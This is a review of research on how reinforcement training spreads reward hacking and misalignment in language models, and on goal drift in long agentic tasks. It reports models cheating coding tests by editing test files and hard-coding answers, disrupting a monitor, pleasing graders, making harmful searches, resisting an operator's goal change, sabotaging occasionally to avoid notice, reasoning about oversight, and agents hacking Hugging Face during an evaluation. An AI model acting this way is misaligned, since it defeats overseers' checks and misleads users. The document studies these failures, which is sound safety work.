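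Their inoculation results were less clear than Anthropic's, and the most misalignment on the monitor and colleague tests appeared in runs with inoculation prompts. But misalignment was fairly rare in this setup. Even supervised training on insecure code raised Olmo 32B's overall score by only about four percentage points, so this model may be less prone to emergent misalignment than Claude.

### Reinforcement without a lesson in cheating

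Another experiment from 2026 used neither the documents nor the hints. The researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b with reinforcement learning in varied, exploitable coding environments and left them to discover the cheats. Both did, and GPT-OSS often wrote that it was going to cheat before doing so. The environments required more than a handful of strategies, and many could not be beaten with one memorised answer.

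The habit spread to some new environments. The trained models tried to cheat much more often than the original models on several tests the researchers had kept out of training, including a chess game against a strong program. In an unfamiliar task about using extra computing power, GPT-OSS also found shortcuts, some of which the researchers had not expected.

In other environments, the models were surprisingly bad at getting reward. In a maze task, the model could have searched its files for the program that set its reward and exploited it. The few times it found the program, it exploited it successfully, but it usually didn't search hard. More generally, the models tended to try the first cheat they thought of and then stop.

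Both models showed almost no misalignment beyond cheating. They scored near zero on the six tests from Anthropic's study before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted the monitor, which it had also done before training. The researchers also tried telling the model during training that reward hacking was evil, which should make cheating stronger evidence of a bad character. Cheating fell for a while and then returned, but emergent misalignment still did not appear.

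The researchers infer that the models had learned a set of habits and a slight drive to use them. The gains were mostly in tasks that resembled the training or made the scoring obvious. This is close to the earlier picture of many local habits, except that each habit covered more than one environment.

The researchers accept that lack of ability may explain some of the failures, but think a model with a strong drive would have explored more. They also slightly penalized long answers during training, which could have discouraged exploration.

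They also caution that almost all of the training involved software engineering, so it put little pressure on the models to learn habits that worked elsewhere, though the models did improve somewhat on other kinds of task. They add that the training may have been too weak. Kimi was particularly hard to train, and a longer or better-tuned run might have produced a more consistent reward-seeker.

The six tests may also have missed misalignment that appears only when prompts resemble the training. Dubiński and colleagues' mixed models looked safe until the prompt contained the right cue. Asking the trained GPT-OSS the same questions in the coding format used in its training would check for this.

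### The jump from 33 to 86 points

Højmark and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about a reward-hacking GPT-OSS 120b. They applied the document method from the o3 study to the choice between list comprehensions and loops. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the reward hacker. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

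The documents did not mention the cheats that the models had learned, so Højmark and colleagues suggest that training had instilled a broad tendency to satisfy the grader. If the models had learned only tricks for beating tests, the documents should not have changed how the models built lists.

The two reward hackers in this comparison may be the same models as in the reinforcement-only experiment, but neither account says so. Both pairs started from the same two models and trained on coding tasks with automatic tests, and in each pair GPT-OSS learned to cheat more readily than Kimi. But Højmark and colleagues say that both of their models, which Redwood Research supplied, learned to alter the test files, while the Kimi model in the reinforcement-only experiment most often hard-coded the expected answers. The two pairs could be different versions from related training runs.

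The results can be compatible even if the models are identical. Højmark and colleagues' documents stated what the grader wanted, and the model could follow that preference with almost no effort. In the maze, the model had to suspect that it could find out how the reward worked, search for the program and then exploit it. Similarly, a student might happily use the font a teacher prefers but never look for the marking scheme, because the student responds to what the teacher rewards without having much drive to discover it.

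The tests also differ in how closely they resemble the training tasks. Short Python tasks are close to the coding problems on which the models learned to cheat. Framing a colleague is far from them, and a model that aims to please a grader has no obvious reason to do it. The reinforcement-only study reports that its trained models sought reward more often than the original models when the scoring was easy to guess. Near-zero misalignment scores are therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't seek reward, and a large gap in coding style does little to show that it is malicious.

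There is still some disagreement about how general the aim is. On most of four sets of tasks, Højmark and colleagues found larger gaps after reward-hacking training, but all four sets involved programming. The promise test was an exception for Kimi, with gaps that were smaller or negative and very uncertain. The change from 33 to 86 therefore shows that training to cheat can affect a different choice in similar work, but not whether it would affect the same model's choices when writing a letter.

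The comparison also uses the original model as its baseline. A better control would be a model given the same amount of reinforcement training on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. Without that control, some of the increase could come from heavy training on automatically scored code rather than from learning to cheat. Such training also preceded the increase in the o3 run.

### A search habit that overrides caution

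Reinforcement learning can weaken safe behaviour even when the training tasks are harmless and the reward is hard to cheat. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models to answer factual questions using a search tool. The reward depended on a correct final answer and the right format. They then compared how each model responded to harmful requests before and after this training.

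In ordinary use, the two versions of each model had refusal scores within one point of each other, at around 92% for Qwen and 97% for Llama. The reinforced Qwen usually turned a harmful request into a safe search, for instance looking up the legal consequences of a crime instead of how to commit it. But the reinforced Llama still made harmful searches in 57.1% of cases with web search, which its high refusal score did not reflect.

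A simple cue that made the model search before it could refuse had a much larger effect. Searches by reinforced Qwen models scored up to 68.6% lower on safety than searches by their instruction-tuned versions, and the drop for Llama was up to 69.6%. The instruction-tuned models often made one safe search and stopped, while the reinforced ones tended to continue with several harmful searches in a row.

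Training can explain this without assuming that the model has a harmful aim. For a factual question, a search that closely matches the request is likely to find the answer, so reinforcement favours such searches. Instruction tuning had taught the model to refuse or redirect harmful requests, and it still did so when its response began with a refusal. When it began with a search instead, it followed the newer habit of matching its searches to the request.

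One direction in the instruction-tuned model's internal activity affected how safe its searches were. Reinforcement training gradually moved the model towards the harmful end of this direction. Penalising that movement during training restored the earlier level of safety without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. The harmful searches therefore seem to draw on something the model already had before reinforcement, just as many reasoning steps are already present in base models.

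### Why similar training spreads differently

The experiments vary in their starting models, in the form of training and in what the researchers counted as misaligned.

| Experiment | Starting model | Training | Spread within similar tasks | Spread beyond them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o, an assistant | Supervised, on insecure code | 65% misaligned answers in coding-like prompts | 20% in ordinary prompts |
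| MacDiarmid and colleagues | A pretrained Anthropic model | Documents or hints about cheats, then reinforcement on code | Learned to cheat on coding tasks | Misaligned in chat and agentic tests; chat safety training fixed only chat |
| Golechha and colleagues, document version | Olmo 3 base models | Documents, instruction tuning, then reinforcement on code | Consistent cheating | 15–65% for framing a colleague, under 4% on Betley and colleagues' questions |
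| Reinforcement-only experiment | GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 | Reinforcement on varied code tasks | More cheating in some new environments, little in others | Near zero on six tests |
| Højmark and colleagues | GPT-OSS 120b | Reinforcement on code, then documents about the grader | Grader gap of 86 points, up from 33 | Tests limited to programming |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen and Llama assistants | Reinforcement on factual questions with search | Far less safe searches after a cue | Refusal almost unchanged without the cue |

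One explanation for the differences is that documents about reward hacking train a model to treat all cheats as one kind of behaviour, perhaps associated with bad characters. Rewarding one cheat would then strengthen the whole association. The reinforcement-only experiment had no such documents and found no broad misalignment, as this explanation predicts. But Anthropic and Golechha et al. both saw some misalignment when they used only prompts, so the documents can't be essential. Describing cheats in the prompt might have a similar effect.

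The nature of the rewarded behaviour may matter too, because giving someone false information harms that person directly, whereas passing a faulty test can look like an acceptable shortcut. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini became broadly misaligned when reinforcement rewarded it for incorrect information or vulnerable code, and the effect was strongest in a "helpful-only" version. Reinforcement can therefore spread misalignment without rewarding cheating on coding tasks, so the use of reinforcement alone can't explain the reinforcement-only result.

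It is harder to tell how the variety of cheats affects misalignment. Golechha and colleagues expect more variety to encourage a general tendency to seek reward, because a model could no longer memorise each cheat, and they think this might also increase misalignment. The reinforcement-only experiment had more variety, but its researchers found less misalignment. They suggest that a model with only a few cheats might come to see itself as a cheater, while one with many might just learn many techniques. They also used different environments and no hints, so the comparison can't show which view is right.

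How far cheating spreads also depends on the model being trained. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* gave models supervised training on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20b each found about 35% of them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. A model that generalises readily under one kind of training may not do so under another. In the reinforcement-only study, supervised training could make both GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi broadly misaligned, but reinforcement on cheating barely changed their behaviour in other areas.

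## Whether agents keep their goals over long tasks and in real use

Most of the tests described so far are short, with a model writing one program, answering one question or talking for a few turns. An agent that works on a project for hours accumulates many messages, tool results and earlier decisions of its own in its context. Researchers use the term "goal drift" for an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal during such a task.

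### Managing a fund under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the model one of two goals, to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No share served both goals. In each step, which represented three months, the model received new share prices and used tools to buy and sell. Over 30 steps, it also received news articles and emails in favour of the other goal, but none contained an instruction to change goals.

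The drift score is the share of its money a model invests in the right companies without pressure, minus the share it invests in them under pressure. If it invests 80% in them without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

None of the four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) was a reasoning model. When the prompt only stated the goal, all of them drifted, with scores from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt added that this was the model's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other. Some of the original drift therefore probably came from how the models interpreted the prompt. A human manager asked to maximise profits might also respond to a report that the fund's companies were polluting a river.

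The emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, qualities that developers train assistants to have. A model that drifts from its assigned goal may therefore be following a steadier aim from its training. That could also explain why the models gave up profits more readily than low emissions, although Arike and colleagues note that the two sets of messages may have differed in other ways.

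### Changing back from a temporary goal

In a harder version, the model was told to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size and then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. It had to check the fund's size and notice when to switch. The profit-seeking phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought in any of 240 runs, and only slight drift in what it failed to sell. Across all the models, keeping the old shares was a bigger problem than buying the wrong new ones.

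To find what caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one token repeated to the same length. Drift fell sharply in nearly every case, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the model's earlier replies with random text. Drift increased with the number of these replies, which suggests that models copy patterns in their own past behaviour. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

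A model under pressure alone can also stay on course for 30 steps by copying what it did in the first, so a low drift score there is weak evidence of a stable goal. The switching test is more informative because pursuing the goal requires different actions from copying earlier ones. Even so, 90,000 tokens is not much for an agent. Arike and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that agents were already producing millions of tokens on some research and engineering problems.

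### Taking over from a model that has drifted

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and two versions each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one that reasons before acting and one that doesn't. With a strongly worded prompt, none showed more than minor fluctuations over 30 steps.

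The researchers then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal. They presented GPT-4o mini's decisions as the new model's own and let the new model continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning Gemini generally drifted further. The reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude typically identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out.

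The persona account predicts something like this, because earlier replies are evidence about what kind of agent is writing, just as examples of compliance are in a many-shot jailbreak. But a model that takes over also inherits a portfolio of the wrong shares, which it has to sell. When models took over after a 32-step temporary goal, most put new money into the right shares but kept the old ones. Prompt wording also mattered in the pressure test, where GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt said that shares it already held counted as part of its budget. Researchers could separate the effect of the earlier replies from that of the portfolio by handing over the portfolio without the replies and, separately, the replies with an empty portfolio.

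In another test, each model pursued profits for 15 steps, and the researchers then edited the system prompt to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning Claude kept pursuing profits. The test counts this as a failure to adopt the new goal, but these models were also the most persistent in following the old one. Such persistence could protect an agent from manipulative emails, but it could also stop the operator from correcting the agent.

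Menon and colleagues also built a hospital simulation, in which the agent orders a queue of emergency patients. It must put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths push it to put the sickest first. Most models recovered much better from inherited drift there than in the fund, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The value of reasoning also varied between tests:

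| Test | Effect of reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash | Effect of reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund, taking over after drift under pressure | Helped | Helped |
| Fund, taking over after a 16-step temporary goal | Helped | Did not help |
| Fund, goal changed in the system prompt | Made no difference, as both versions switched | Helped |
| Fund, user contradicts the system prompt | Did not help | Helped |
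| Hospital, pressure from messages and deaths | Helped | Reasoning version drifted more |

With only five or ten runs per test, some of these differences may be due to chance. These differences also provide little evidence about reinforcement learning. Users can switch reasoning on or off in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so comparing the two settings of the same model mainly measures the effect of reasoning at the time of use. The GPT-5 models drifted least, but the study included no version of them trained without outcome reinforcement.

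### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A long task also gives an agent more chances to make random mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably. They ran the same model on the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

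In one version of the calculation, each answer is a list of numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0s for the others. Suppose a question has four options, and a model picks the right one in 40% of runs and the same wrong one in 60%. A wrong answer differs from the right one by 1 in two places, so its squared error is 2, and the average squared error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The model's average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0). The bias² term is its squared distance from the right answer, (1, 0, 0, 0), which is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. The remaining 0.48, or 40% of the error, is variance.

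A second model is also right in 40% of runs but gives each of the three wrong answers in 20%. Its error is still 1.2, but its bias² term is lower, at 0.36 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.48, so variance makes up 60% of the error.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models, all with reasoning. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and the model-written questions described earlier about self-preservation and similar aims. Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions.

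Harder questions also lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long ones were much less consistent, although they were about as accurate. But when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, inconsistency fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So length itself may not be the cause, and a model might reason for longer when it is already confused.

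Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but less consistent errors on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

### Does variance count against a stable goal?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that they switch between their technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word.

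A worked example supports the objection. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 90% of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 10%. Its error is 0.2 and its bias² is 0.02, so variance makes up 90% of the error and its error-incoherence is 0.9. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an error-incoherence of zero, so it counts as far more coherent than the first model, which is usually right.

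The measure also can't distinguish accidental errors from deliberate ones. If the first model sabotaged only 10% of its tasks, because doing so more often would attract attention, variance would still make up 90% of its error.

Runs can also vary because the model takes on different personas, each reliably pursuing its own goal. In that case, related decisions within a run should agree, whereas poor execution should scatter mistakes within each run. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* similarly argues that the measure combines failures with different causes.

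Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error). The researchers infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it over many steps.

High variance can hide even a goal with large effects. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Similarly, if an agent favours one company in 52% of its choices, any single choice looks random. Over 10,000 independent choices, it would choose that company about 400 more times than its rival, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 100.

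High variance is therefore good evidence of unreliable execution but weak evidence against a stable goal. The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that training had rewarded roughly what its designers intended. When training rewards something else, they expect bias to become the main source of error in more capable models. We can therefore learn little about reward hacking from their results. We also can't tell whether reinforcement makes errors more or less consistent, because the study didn't compare reasoning models with their base versions.

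### Effort, distraction and mistaken beliefs

An agent may keep a goal and still put less effort into some parts of the task. In the block-stacking study, Everitt and colleagues made one task harder by replacing 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes interrupting it with passages from Wikipedia. Two models still carried out a building plan as well when it was part of the larger task as when it was the only task. Context length did not explain the drop in measuring described earlier. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one.

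Telling a model that its answer didn't matter made it perform worse. But models kept roughly the same ranking across tasks, and most of those that ranked higher were also more willing to rebuild a tower after it fell. This suggests that models' willingness to pursue an assigned goal is partly stable, but it doesn't show whether aims acquired in training are equally stable.

Models can also be distracted from their goals. In the maze study by Arghal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door. When two equally short routes led to the finish and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect it associates keys with progress in games. If so, an association from its training text was competing with the goal in the prompt.

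A wrong move may also result from a wrong belief. Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The probes identified roughly 70% of the squares correctly, and on average placed the agent and the finish within two squares of their true positions. The researchers then worked out the best moves in the reconstructed maze. About 58% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right there.

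The model may therefore have been heading for the finish with only a rough idea of where it was. But some of these matches would occur by chance, because there are only four possible moves and two are often equally good. The probes also don't prove that the model used this rough idea to choose its moves. In early tests, the researchers altered the activity at a single layer, in the kind of position where the probes had read the map, and the model's choices did not change. Its choices changed only when they altered all the layers at once, at certain other positions.

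A probe could predict the model's next move 42% of the time before the model reasoned and 66% of the time afterwards. But after reasoning, the probes had more difficulty recovering the map and plans of five or more moves. Reasoning may focus the model on its immediate action at the expense of the wider plan, which could matter in long tasks. However, this result comes from one small model in a simple maze.

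### Reasoning about graders in live traffic

These agents all worked in simulations, but OpenAI also looked for metagaming in samples of real traffic. Metagaming is reasoning about scoring or oversight, and it became more common during o3's training. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of recent internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in ChatGPT.

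OpenAI warns that the rates are not comparable between models. The rates are also in different units. If each turn had an independent 0.03% chance of containing metagaming, a ten-turn conversation would have about a 0.3% chance of containing it.

Both rates are far below the 2.7% to 58.3% measured for the released o3 in the alignment tests described earlier. But in those tests honesty or safety conflicted with success, which is not the case in most real requests. The true rates may also be higher, because the reviewers could confirm only cases that had already been flagged and reasoning that the model had written down.

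The model sometimes thought about scoring or oversight during real work, but none of the confirmed samples showed awareness of the deployment environment. We might expect this if the model had carried over a habit from training. The rates don't measure whether these thoughts changed what the model did.

A low average could also hide a problem in particular settings. OpenAI gives the example of a model that behaves well only when it believes someone is monitoring it. Such a model might act differently for a customer whose sensitive data made it think nobody was keeping logs. A random sample of traffic would contain few of these cases, and strict privacy rules might exclude them altogether.

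In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

An interest in the scorer can evidently lead agents to act well outside their assigned test. But these agents were still being scored, so the incident is weaker evidence about how similar models behave in ordinary work with no scorer.

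### Why real use cannot isolate the effect of training

Companies use assistants and reasoning models, not base models, to manage software projects and answer customers, so there is no live data for directly comparing a reinforcement-trained agent with its base model.

Comparisons between deployed models have a similar problem, because their tools, prompts and training all differ at once. A coding agent may have had more outcome reinforcement than a chat assistant, but it also has a command line, longer tasks and a system prompt about finishing the job. If its reasoning mentions hidden tests more often, any of these could be the reason. Mentioning them may also be appropriate, since software projects often have automatic tests that run after a change. Task difficulty differs too, because users give their hardest tasks to the models they consider most capable.

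Statistical adjustment can't fully solve this, because there may be no cases of a less reinforced model doing the same kind of work with the same tools. A developer could create such cases by sending a random sample of suitable requests to two checkpoints that differ only in their amount of outcome reinforcement, with the same prompt and tools for both. The developer would also have to choose tasks that both checkpoints can do.

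OpenAI notes that developers turn misbehaviour they catch in real use into new tests, then improve their models against those tests. Later records of real use may therefore contain fewer easily detected failures, even if the models' underlying aims have not changed.
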